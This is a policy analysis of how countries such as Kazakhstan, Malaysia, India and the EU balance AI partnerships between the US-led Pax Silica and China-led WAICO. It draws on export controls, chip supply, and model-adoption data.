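Malaysia's October 2025 agreement with the United States, which included alignment clauses, tested how China would respond to such deals. In November the Chinese ministry told Malaysian officials that it had "grave concerns" about parts of the text and asked Malaysia to consider its long-term national interests. China did not publicly punish Malaysia, perhaps because the agreement still needed ratification and its harshest clauses had not been used.

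China has punished companies from other countries for helping Washington. In October 2025 it accused five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, of assisting an American investigation into Chinese shipping, and barred Chinese companies and individuals from dealing with them. It suspended this measure too after the truce. Hanwha had been investing in American shipyards, a project that Seoul had promoted in its trade talks with Trump, so the sanctions served as a warning to South Korea as well as the company.

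Beijing is strictest about Taiwan. It demands full exclusivity, so governments that want diplomatic relations with China may not recognise Taiwan. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. After Japan's prime minister said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, China in January 2026 banned exports of goods with possible military uses to Japan's armed forces and to anyone who might strengthen them.

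Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so this demand could one day affect AI partnerships directly. A country can buy chips from TSMC without upsetting Beijing, but a formal chip supply agreement with Taiwan's government would be riskier, particularly if it treated Taiwan as a state. Pax Silica avoids some of this risk by keeping Taiwan as an observer.

### Limits on China's own models

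In August 2026, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models, but none were publicly known to have taken effect by early December. Officials could have instructed companies privately, as Washington did with Anthropic, so the lack of a published rule is weaker evidence that no limits exist than it would be for minerals.

China could use its export control law to restrict foreign access to its AI models. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export permit, which gave it a say over the sale. It could list the weights of advanced models in the same way. That would stop developers from publishing new models, but people abroad would keep the copies they had already downloaded. For models that users reach over the internet, the government could simply order companies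 to refuse foreign customers.

Chinese security officials might want such limits for the same reasons as their American counterparts. In the DigiChina forum, Lee wrote that Beijing feared American companies would build powerful cyberattack tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese networks exposed. If a Chinese model became that capable, these officials would have reason to keep it from American hackers. They might also want to save scarce chips for Chinese users, though people who download a model don't run it on the developer's chips.

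A ban would badly damage China's diplomacy. Free models are where its offer most clearly beats the American one, and a ban would show foreign users that China can cut them off too. In the worked example, it would raise *s*, the risk of a Chinese cut-off, in the field where that risk now looks lowest. A gradual move away from open release is more likely than a ban, and companies have commercial reasons to start it themselves. In September 2025, Alibaba kept the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, private while still publishing smaller ones.

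### Whether China demands exclusivity

China has made no public demand on AI like the one in the State Department's draft letter. Xi said at WAICO's launch that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo by one country, as Stanciuc reported. Beijing raised no public objection to Kazakhstan's membership of Pax Silica. Kazakhstan's President Tokayev said at the WAICO launch that the organization could become a leading international institution in AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

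This openness suits China's position. In the worked example, a country that Beijing forced to choose would keep its American partnership, worth 10, and drop the Chinese one, worth 6. If better Chinese chips raised the value of the Chinese partnership to 12, a Chinese demand would succeed, and Beijing would have much less reason to hold back. Its conduct over minerals suggests that it might then force countries to choose.

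China's current demands are narrower. It wants other countries to stay out of measures aimed at China, keep its rare earths away from foreign militaries, and treat Taiwan as part of China. A third country can meet all three conditions and still run its whole government on American AI. But it may not be able to meet them while doing everything Washington asks, since Washington uses both the Malaysian agreement and the November chip rule to enlist other countries in restricting China. A country that accepts enough American conditions may therefore break a Chinese one, even though Beijing never asked it to choose an AI partner.

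China's critics also doubt that WAICO will be as open as it sounds. It is based in Shanghai, China founded it and has by far the largest economy of any member, and members such as Russia, Belarus and Iran are under American sanctions. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, described it as an attempt to shape the rules for technology outside the UN system. Yet UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals. He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which applies to China as well as the United States.

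The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is the best precedent. China founded it in Beijing, and in 2015 the United States urged its allies to stay out. Britain, Germany and many others joined anyway, and none had to leave the World Bank. China has about 26 percent of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 75 percent. In 2023 the bank's Canadian communications chief resigned, saying Communist Party members controlled it, and Canada froze its ties. The bank denied this. In March 2022, within days of the invasion of Ukraine, it had suspended its business with Russia and Belarus, although China refused to join the sanctions.

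But rich democracies held a large share of the bank's votes, and the bank needed a good credit rating to borrow cheaply from Western investors. WAICO has neither restraint so far. If Beijing later wanted to use WAICO against American technology, the members best placed to object would be countries like Brazil and Indonesia, which have reasons to keep buying from both sides.

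## How Kazakhstan, Southeast Asia, India and the European Union respond

Kazakhstan is the best available test of whether a third country can refuse to choose between the US and China. Many countries want to keep buying AI from both powers, but Kazakhstan has also joined both powers' organisations. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement on 16 July. By early December, almost four months after the State Department's draft letter leaked, it had not publicly left either.

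### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China and gets most of its imports from them, 32.2 percent from China and 27 percent from Russia, according to the Atlas Institute's *A Message to Europe*. Kazakh governments have long tried to offset this by also courting Western partners, an approach they call multi-vector foreign policy. Kukeyeva argues in *From Balancing to Active Hedging* that the war in Ukraine exposed the limits of this approach in 2022. Since then, Kazakhstan has hedged more actively, using its seats in international forums to gain economically and politically.

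By that standard, Kazakhstan's decision to join two AI organisations in three weeks was fairly routine. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan* reported that President Tokayev had publicly backed China's plan for WAICO in September 2025. Kazakhstan had therefore supported the rival organisation for nine months when Washington recruited it.

Kazakhstan needs technology from both the United States and China. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that both national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s and that the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Developers built the two flagship Kazakh-language models on weights published by Meta.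 Another national model, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, while Kazakh teachers use OpenAI's products under a national licence, according to Allen Alekeyev's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times.

Kazakhstan's government hopes its membership in Pax Silica will bring investment to process minerals at home and make components for batteries and chips, while membership in WAICO offers status and a say in the rules. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, Tokayev sat beside Xi and spoke before two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. He also offered to host WAICO's first session in Astana, according to the Kazakh newspaper Ak Zhaiyk. Hosting it would make leaving WAICO more embarrassing.

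Neither China nor the United States is clearly outbidding the other in Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia reported that the $15 billion of Chinese agreements that July included Huawei projects, robotics, and AI for the car industry. But Kazakhstan had signed about $17 billion of agreements with the United States in November 2025. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and United States Signed Agreements Worth 17 Billion Dollars* lists a $1.1 billion deal to develop two tungsten deposits and a letter of intent for 18 Boeing airliners. Both totals are announced figures, and much of the money has little to do with AI.

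### What Kazakhstan can bargain with

*Kazakhstan* (Kassenova, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures of power but says its location and resources make it matter to others. Most notably, Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025. It also produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum, according to The Times of Central Asia, and a company there plans a plant that would make 15 tonnes of gallium a year. That is a tiny amount compared with China's output, but it could cover a large part of American demand.

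Uranium, however, gives Kazakhstan little immediate leverage over the United States. If Kazakhstan stopped selling it, American reactors would keep running because utilities hold well over a year's supply, and Kazakhstan would lose the income long before they ran short. Kazakhstan has a stronger bargaining position on mines and refineries that have not yet been built, because the United States wants new sources of gallium and tungsten outside China and the Kazakh government decides who gets to develop them.

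Kazakhstan can also argue that minerals are less sensitive than chips, because selling uranium can't reveal a processor design to Beijing. Under Secretary Helberg accepted this distinction at the Hudson Institute in January 2026. When asked about countries close to China, such as Kazakhstan, he replied that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity". The WAICO agreement doesn't seem to restrict mineral projects either. Kazakhstan's published summary of it mentions no commitments on data sharing, access to computing power, procurement or controlled technology.

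The difficulty is that Kazakhstan wants to do more than sell minerals. In June 2026 its AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. They plan to build a data centre at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. According to the AI minister, the site will hold 100,000 AI processors, including Nvidia's GB300, at a planned cost of $10 billion. RUSI reported that he wants 186 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. By comparison, Washington's first large authorisation for G42 covered up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, and G42 had already phased out its Chinese hardware.

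The July agreements with Chinese companies also include the same development, the Data Center Valley. An American inspector could therefore find a Chinese partner next to the Nvidia servers, possibly in the same complex. Helberg's distinction protects Kazakhstan's existing business but does much less for the business it most wants, because Washington would have to license the chips.

### From the leak to the Miami summit

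Kazakhstan responded to the leaked letter mainly by continuing to work with China on AI. On 18 August, four days after Reuters described the draft, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to jointly build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). They had presumably planned this before the leak, but they didn't postpone it.

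Around the start of September, Tokayev told Xinhua that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure". He added that Kazakhstan's approach was in line with Beijing's. He did not mention the letter, and The Times of Central Asia found no established link between the two.

A month later Tokayev backed an American initiative. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary AI safety rules at the White House, known as the Washington Model. Tokayev soon proposed spreading the model worldwide, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Seeks to Take Trump’s AI ‘Washington Model’ Global* (2026). He risked little by doing so, because the signatories are American companies and endorsing their promises requires no break with China. In Alekeyev's view, Astana offers Washington support for its norms and a platform for promoting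 them, while Beijing gets Kazakhstan's presence in its institution.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang visited Astana in October. On 6 November, Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan co-hosted a meeting on AI security under the Aqaba Process, a Jordanian-led security forum. Three days later, Alekeyev wrote that the State Department had still not sent its letter and that Astana had not commented on it. He may only have been repeating the August reports, so his account is weak evidence of what diplomats said in private.

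On 5 December the AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, argued in *Kazakhstan’s deputy PM*, a Newsweek article, that foreign companies that build their own AI applications become steady customers for American computing power and software (Madiyev, 2026). Tokayev is due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump invited him a year earlier, before WAICO existed, so the invitation does not show approval of the double membership. But Washington has not publicly withdrawn it.

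If American pressure grows, Kazakhstan can easily delay ratifying the WAICO treaty, which only China and Russia were publicly known to have approved by early December. Tokayev could wait a year or two, telling Beijing that Kazakhstan had signed and Washington that it had not yet joined. Sánchez, the consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that American pressure could easily backfire, and that on some issues Astana would not choose Washington over Beijing.

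In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*, the Ankara think tank ANKASAM doubts that the region's balancing goes much beyond diplomacy, because Chinese investment and infrastructure still dominate its digital economy. Kazakhstan's Nvidia supercomputers are an exception, but only in computing hardware. Neighbouring Uzbekistan has joined only WAICO but also wants to work with both sides. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said in August that American companies offer cutting-edge chips and models while Chinese open models are much cheaper, and "we would like to have access to both", according to Eurasianet.

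### Four choices in Southeast Asia

Singapore, the Philippines, Indonesia and Malaysia all trade more goods with China than with any other country and all want American chips, but they have dealt with the two powers quite differently.

| Country | Choice | Main gain | Main risk | Licence list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founding signatory of Pax Silica | An early voice in the coalition | Chinese displeasure | Yes |
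| Philippines | Signed in April 2026 | A planned industrial zone | Loss of control over the site | No |
| Indonesia | Founding signatory of WAICO, hosts Nvidia chips | Business with both powers | American licence delays | Yes |
| Malaysia | Seeks both Nvidia and Huawei chips | Data-centre investment from both powers | Pressure from both powers | Yes |

Singapore could sign the Declaration early because signing committed it to little that it wasn't already doing. Its government estimates that the country makes about a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of the world's chipmaking equipment. Singapore lets the US Navy use its port, although the two countries have no mutual defence treaty. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That prosecution probably supported American export controls more than anything in the Declaration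 did.

Singapore risks Chinese retaliation. In 2016, Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles returning from exercises in Taiwan and kept them for about two months. Many Singaporeans took this as a warning from Beijing. Signing the Pax Silica Declaration was much safer than training soldiers in Taiwan, because the declaration does not mention China or Taiwan.

The Philippines had less trouble deciding which side to join. It has a defence treaty with the United States and relies on it in disputes with China in the South China Sea. It has worried mainly about control over its own territory. The planned zone at New Clark City lies on land that was once part of an American military reservation, and in 1991 the Philippine Senate voted to end the American bases. The reported request for American law and diplomatic immunity revived that old grievance, and the project has met with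 domestic protest. Despite being a treaty ally, the Philippines bargained and refused the request.

If the zone succeeds, the Philippines could process more of its minerals at home. It mines more nickel than any country except Indonesia, but ships most of the ore abroad unprocessed, much of it to China. Relying on Chinese buyers also leaves the country open to pressure. In 2012, during a dispute over a shoal, Chinese inspectors left Philippine bananas rotting in port.

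Indonesia helped found WAICO and kept buying from Nvidia. In 2024 the telecoms company Indosat and Nvidia announced a $200 million AI centre in Surakarta. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for another data centre, in Jakarta, to serve the Shanghai company INF Tech. American rules allowed this at the time, but the November 2026 rule would require a licence for an arrangement of that size.

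Indonesia also mines more than half of the world's nickel. In 2020 it banned exports of the ore, which forced companies that wanted the ore to build smelters in Indonesia, and Kazakhstan would like to do something similar with its own minerals. But Chinese companies built and own most of the Indonesian smelters, so Indonesia cannot easily use nickel to pressure China, and the United States cannot get much Indonesian nickel without dealing with Chinese owners.

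Malaysia has attracted the most data-centre money of the four, partly because it welcomes both American and Chinese companies. Microsoft, Google and ByteDance have each announced investments of roughly $2 billion there. The local company YTL is building data centres with Nvidia chips. The withdrawn announcement about Huawei's Ascend chips showed that at least some officials wanted those too. Malaysia is also trying to move from packaging chips to designing them. In 2025 it agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training.

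To reassure Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits and 30 days' notice for exports of advanced American AI chips in July 2025. Three months later, it accepted alignment clauses in its trade agreement with the United States. Malaysia was still on the November licence list despite both steps. A Malaysian data centre that depends on Nvidia chips and Chinese tenants can now lose either through a decision in Washington. Beijing has already complained about the trade agreement.

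### Why India joined late

India was absent from the first Pax Silica signing in December 2025, although it has a huge market and more AI engineers than most of the founders. The opposition Congress party blamed the worsening relationship between Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Washington had raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent in August, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. Helberg said trade talks were a separate matter and that the first meeting had brought together countries central to chip manufacturing.

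His explanation fits Japan and South Korea but not Australia, which was included mainly for its minerals. The tariff dispute probably mattered, but Sergio Gor, the American ambassador, announced in mid-January 2026 that India would be invited, about three weeks before Trump and Modi agreed to lower the tariffs. India signed on 20 February, during an international AI summit in New Delhi. Washington seems to have wanted India to join even before the tariff dispute ended, and Delhi seems to have waited until signing was politically easier.

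Staying out of the coalition had done India little harm. Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment there three days before the first signing, and Amazon raised its planned investment there to $35 billion the day after Microsoft's announcement. Investors evidently cared more about India's market than about whether it had joined.

Joining also required India to give up little. After a border clash with China in 2020, India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, and it later kept Huawei out of its 5G trials. It had therefore given up much Chinese technology for its own reasons before Washington asked it to join, and a demand to stay out of WAICO would do it little harm. But India has not shut out Chinese AI completely. In January 2025, its technology minister said it would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would let people use them without sending data to China.

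India hedges mostly against the United States. It buys Russian weapons and oil, belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia, and concluded trade negotiations with the EU in January 2026. It also subsidises computing power for Indian developers through a programme of about $1.2 billion, so that some can train their own models. India will not give up these hedges because of the new American duties proposed in November.

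### Why the European Commission signed

In June 2026, the European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package and later joined Pax Silica, an American coalition. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly address different dependencies. Pax Silica might help Europe get minerals without relying on China. The package is mainly about chips, cloud services and AI, where Europe relies heavily on American companies.

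The Commission had also promised much of this already, and the Declaration's wording was easy to accept compared with that earlier promise. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones.

The Commission also had reason to sign because member states were already doing so on their own. Finland, Greece and Sweden had signed before the June summit, and Germany and Portugal signed that month. If the Commission had stayed out, Washington could have kept dealing with European capitals separately, as Stanciuc thinks it prefers to do. Signing at least let the Commission take part alongside the member states, but it did not give the Commission control over the subjects that matter most to Washington. National governments still decide on export licences and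 have the final say on blocking foreign investments.

After Italy joined in July, six of the 27 EU governments had signed, or seven counting the Netherlands. France, Spain and Poland had not. France has its own AI company, Mistral, and has long kept its distance from American technology policy. Spain has been more relaxed about Huawei. After it emerged in 2025 that Spain stored court-ordered wiretaps on Huawei equipment, the chairmen of the US congressional intelligence committees asked Washington to review its intelligence sharing with Madrid. Germany has signed even though China was its largest trading partner in 2025.

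In January 2026 the Commission proposed requiring all EU member states to remove high-risk suppliers from their mobile networks. That would bind them much more than Pax Silica does. It would also be a European decision, which national parliaments may find easier to defend than a demand from Washington, so the Commission can cut some Chinese technology out of Europe and still refuse to join an American bloc.

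### What gives a country room to hedge

| Case | Scarce asset | Defence treaty with the US | Domestic AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Uranium and other minerals | No | Low |
| Singapore | Chip plants | No | Medium |
| Philippines | Nickel | Yes | Low |
| Indonesia | Nickel | No | Low |
| Malaysia | Chip packaging, data-centre sites | No | Medium |
| India | Market size, engineers | No | High |
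| EU | Lithography machines | Most members, through NATO | High |

A scarce asset is often a country's best protection, but how well it protects depends on what the rival could do with it. Uranium and ASML's lithography machines are both hard to replace, yet Washington has so far tolerated Kazakhstan's hedging, while it has pressed the Dutch for years to stop sales to China. The machines would help China catch up in chipmaking, whereas Kazakh uranium in a Chinese reactor does little to close the gap in AI. In the worked example's terms, *d*, the extra gain to Washington if a partner gives China up, is high for the machines and low for the uranium. A country has the most room to hedge when Washington needs its asset and doesn't much mind if China has it too.

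Security dependence on the United States explains fairly well why the Philippines, Japan and South Korea signed. Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO because of Russia, also signed before most of the EU. But Poland, which relies on American troops as much as almost any country in Europe, did not sign, while Singapore and India signed without a mutual defense treaty with the United States. Kazakhstan's formal military alliance is with Russia, so the United States cannot pressure it by threatening to withdraw a promise of protection.

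A country's trade dependence on China doesn't reliably predict which agreements it signs. Dependence is high in all four Southeast Asian countries, yet each made a different choice. Australia sends about a third of its goods exports to China and was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Trade with China may instead limit what governments do after signing. A country can sign a declaration that doesn't mention China and then avoid any measure that would provoke Beijing.

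Domestic capacity helps India and the EU because it would let them tolerate a worse offer from either power for a while. Indonesia and Kazakhstan have little such capacity and hedge because they have to buy nearly everything from others, but they could not hold out as long. Their data-centre plans would stop if Washington withheld chips and China had none to spare.

A country's freedom to work with both the United States and China also depends on its ambitions. The United Arab Emirates had money and energy that Washington wanted, yet it gave up Chinese hardware to get the best chips in large numbers. A government that is content with older chips and open-weight models has more freedom. Kazakhstan will lose some of its own if it insists on 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors.

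With seven cases and this many factors, some explanation will fit almost any outcome. Washington also hasn't publicly forced any of these countries to choose, so they may have less room to hedge than it seems. Kazakhstan's chip licences will be better evidence of how much room it has than its remaining on a membership list.

### Middle powers try to build a third option

Countries too weak to bargain alone can pool their resources. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers (countries with some international influence that are not great powers) to work together. On AI, he wanted democracies to avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant cloud companies). Canada is only an observer in Pax Silica.

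Governments have announced several partnerships of this kind. Australia, Canada and India started a technology partnership in November 2025, and Canada and Germany agreed on a "sovereign technology" alliance in February 2026. Neither began with a large shared budget.

The projects that do have money are still small. Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, started with $400 million and hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years. Because its backers include Google and Salesforce as well as the French government, it is an awkward alternative to American companies. OpenEuroLLM, in which about 20 European organisations are building open models for European languages, has a budget of €37.4 million. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026, about 1,600 times Current AI's starting fund.

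Europe has done better with shared computers. The EU and Germany paid for JUPITER, a €500 million supercomputer in western Germany that researchers from many European countries can use. The EU also wants to mobilise €20 billion for much larger AI centres. But JUPITER runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and any new centre built with leading processors will probably have to use American ones too. European governments can decide who uses these machines and which models are trained on them, but they need an American supplier to replace the chips.

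Supporters of a joint AI developer cite Airbus, through which European countries became a serious rival to Boeing. But Airbus could sell one aircraft design for decades, while a frontier model falls behind within months. Each government would also want the laboratories and data centres on its own soil. A more modest project could avoid some of these problems by adapting open-weight models, although the best of those are Chinese.

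It would cost third countries much less to bargain together than to build AI together. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control stages of chipmaking that neither the United States nor China can replace quickly, and Kazakhstan and Indonesia have minerals that both want. If such countries agreed on what conditions to accept, each would have less reason to fear that the others would give in first. But Washington can divide them by offering each one different terms, as sellers did in Landeo and Spier's experiment. It can offer Germany joint research, Kazakhstan a chip licence and Indonesia a loan, and deal with whichever country answers first.

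## Whether countries' use of technology follows their memberships

If the world were dividing into AI blocs, Pax Silica's members would be moving away from Chinese chips and models, and WAICO's members away from American ones. Kazakhstan and Indonesia don't fit this pattern, because both helped found WAICO but host Nvidia chips. However, about 60 third countries have joined one coalition or the other, so two exceptions prove little about the rest. Figures on computers, downloads and chatbots cover many more countries, but most of these figures date from 2025, before most governments had signed on to either coalition.

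### Who has signed what

By late October 2026, 25 countries and the EU had signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The State Department called Paraguay the 26th signatory when its foreign minister signed on 23 October, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026).

That number can be reconstructed. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* lists 14 members in May. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) names ten more from June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, the EU and Kazakhstan. Italy joined in July and Paraguay in October.

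The earlier count had three errors. Paraguay joined in October, not June. The Netherlands is a full signatory, as its government announced in June in *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The State Department's numbering is complete without Portugal, which some public lists include. Portugal may have signed only the AI Opportunity Statement. Six EU governments have therefore signed the Declaration themselves, and the other 21 take part only through the EU.

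Similar names cause some of the confusion. In *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that Estonia had become an observer and signed the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", evidently the AI Opportunity Statement. Even reporters with good access disagreed about the totals. Banjo (2026), in *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group*, called Norway the 15th member, while Norway counted itself as the 14th. Jewish Insider, in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), reported nine new parties in June instead of ten.

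The AI Opportunity Statement has 35 signatories, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) describes as "countries and regions". At least nine of them have not signed the Declaration. Estonia is one and Bahrain is another, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Lithuania's foreign ministry proposed joining the Declaration in August, according to the Office of the Government of Lithuania's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026). Lithuania had not signed when Paraguay became the 26th signatory, since otherwise Paraguay would have been the 27th.

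China's total is harder to check. Beijing says WAICO has 38 founding members. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) counts China among the first 29, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more, which leaves one unexplained. The ministry's account of the first ceremony names only six of the 29 signatories. Some public lists also put Singapore in WAICO, but neither of the ministry's accounts mentions it, so Kazakhstan is still the only confirmed member of both coalitions.

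| Position | UN member states |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration only | 24 |
| WAICO only | 37 |
| Both | 1 |
| Neither | 131 |

These figures include the United States and China. About two-thirds of the world's governments have joined neither coalition. If the EU's signature counted for all its members, the last row would fall to 110, which is still more than half of all governments.

Only ten of the Declaration's 26 signatories signed the stricter San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology in November. Combs lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither Kazakhstan nor any EU country signed it. If an American AI bloc is forming, these ten are its most likely members.

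A country's membership often does not show which technology it will use. When Paraguay joined, the two governments promised to use its minerals and hydropower for AI infrastructure, but they named no mine, data centre or American company.

### Where the computers are and who made the chips

The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in 2026 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent, according to Tanner and colleagues. All other countries, whether in either coalition or neither, shared the remaining 10 percent or so.

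The panel's figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which used public information on 500 machines and estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power. Chinese owners disclose especially little, so China's true share could be quite different. The figures also record where a machine is, not who uses it. A lawyer in Brazil who uses ChatGPT may be relying on a computer in Texas, which doesn't count toward Brazil's total.

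Cloud services give a better idea of what a foreign company can rent. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, of Oxford University, checked the websites of nine large cloud companies to find where each offered AI chips. The New York Times reported their results in June 2025. Only 32 countries had hubs offering these chips. American companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, and most of the chips in the hubs were Nvidia's. These totals include hubs in the companies' home countries but exclude government supercomputers and the private data centres of companies such as Meta.

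Chinese cloud companies thus have a substantial presence abroad, but Chinese chips hardly do, because Huawei has few to spare for export. A WAICO member that wants a large data centre outside China still has to turn to Nvidia, as Kazakhstan and Indonesia have done. Russia and Iran can't legally buy Nvidia's chips, but the American controls that bar these sales long predate WAICO. American licence decisions explain which countries have AI chips much better than membership of any group does.

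### Downloads of open-weight models

Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million times for Google's open-weight models and 227 million for Meta's. Lazarus (2026) cites these figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side*. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, and other developers have built over 300,000 variants on them.

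Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. A company's software may download the same model every time it runs an automatic test, so one office can produce thousands of downloads, while another company can serve a million customers from a single download. Small models also attract many more downloads than large ones, and Alibaba publishes a lot of small models.

The size of China's lead depends heavily on the method of counting. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, sorted 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads by the developer's country. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent and American developers for 15.8 percent. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and groups without a clear nationality, many of whom modify other people's models.

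Neither set of figures lists downloads by country, so neither shows whether WAICO's members prefer Qwen. Some American companies use it. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent. If Chinese models are spreading inside the United States, a third country's use of them is weak evidence that it has joined a Chinese bloc.

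### Chatbots and paid use

Microsoft has published the best-known estimates of chatbot use by country. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in each country from anonymised device data, adjusted for differences in internet access, population and the kinds of devices people own. The countries with the highest shares look very much like a bloc.

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share | Known WAICO member |
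|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | Yes |
| Belarus | 56% | Yes |
| Cuba | 49% | Yes |
| Russia | 43% | Yes |
| Iran | 25% | Yes |
| Syria | 23% | No |

But the estimates describe 2025, and WAICO had no members until July 2026, so joining can't have caused the pattern. More likely, bad relations with Washington caused both. Sanctions and company policies keep the leading American chatbots out of these countries, at least officially, so people there turned to DeepSeek, and their governments had little to lose by signing a Chinese treaty.

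Countries where people can freely choose a chatbot are a better test. Microsoft put DeepSeek's share at 11 to 14 percent in Ethiopia, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Niger, well above its share in Europe or North America. Price probably explains much of the difference. Other chatbots still had more than 85 percent of the market.

Many people in poorer countries do not use AI. Microsoft estimated that 14.1 percent of working-age people in the Global South had used it in the second half of 2025, compared with 24.7 percent in the Global North. WAICO's members are mostly in the Global South, so most of their future users have yet to choose a product. Data on which products people used in 2025 could therefore be a very poor guide to later use.

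Microsoft's estimates of Chinese use are probably too low. They cover only DeepSeek, not chatbots from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others. They also miss open-weight models run on private servers. If an Ethiopian bank ran Qwen inside its own app, its customers and Microsoft might not know.

Developers who pay for models by the token leave clearer records. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2025) covers 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can send requests to models from many companies. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of weekly tokens on average over the year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks.

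Based on customers' billing addresses, about 47 percent of the traffic came from the United States, 9 percent from Singapore and only 6 percent from China. Some of the Singaporean accounts may belong to Chinese companies. Even if customers billed in China had used only Chinese open-weight models, roughly half the use of those models would have come from elsewhere. At least part of the use outside China probably came from the founding signatories of Pax Silica.

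But OpenRouter's customers are unusually interested in comparing models and in price, while most large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Google or a cloud provider. Chinese models' share of all paid use outside China is therefore probably much lower than 13 percent.

### Which side people say they would choose

Every year, the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asks Southeast Asian officials, academics, business people, journalists and activists whether ASEAN should choose China or the United States if it were forced to align with one. In 2024, 50.5 percent chose China. In early 2025, 52.3 percent of 2,023 respondents chose the United States, but the results varied widely by country. In the Philippines, 86.4 percent of respondents chose the United States, while 72.2 percent in Indonesia and 70.8 percent in Malaysia chose China.

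The Philippine and Indonesian answers fit what those governments later signed, but Vietnam's do not. In 2024, 79 percent of respondents in Vietnam preferred the United States, but the country joined WAICO in 2026. The survey question is also about alignment in general, not AI, and it does not allow respondents to choose neither side, which most would prefer. When another question in 2024 asked how ASEAN should handle the rivalry, only 8 percent said it should choose a side.

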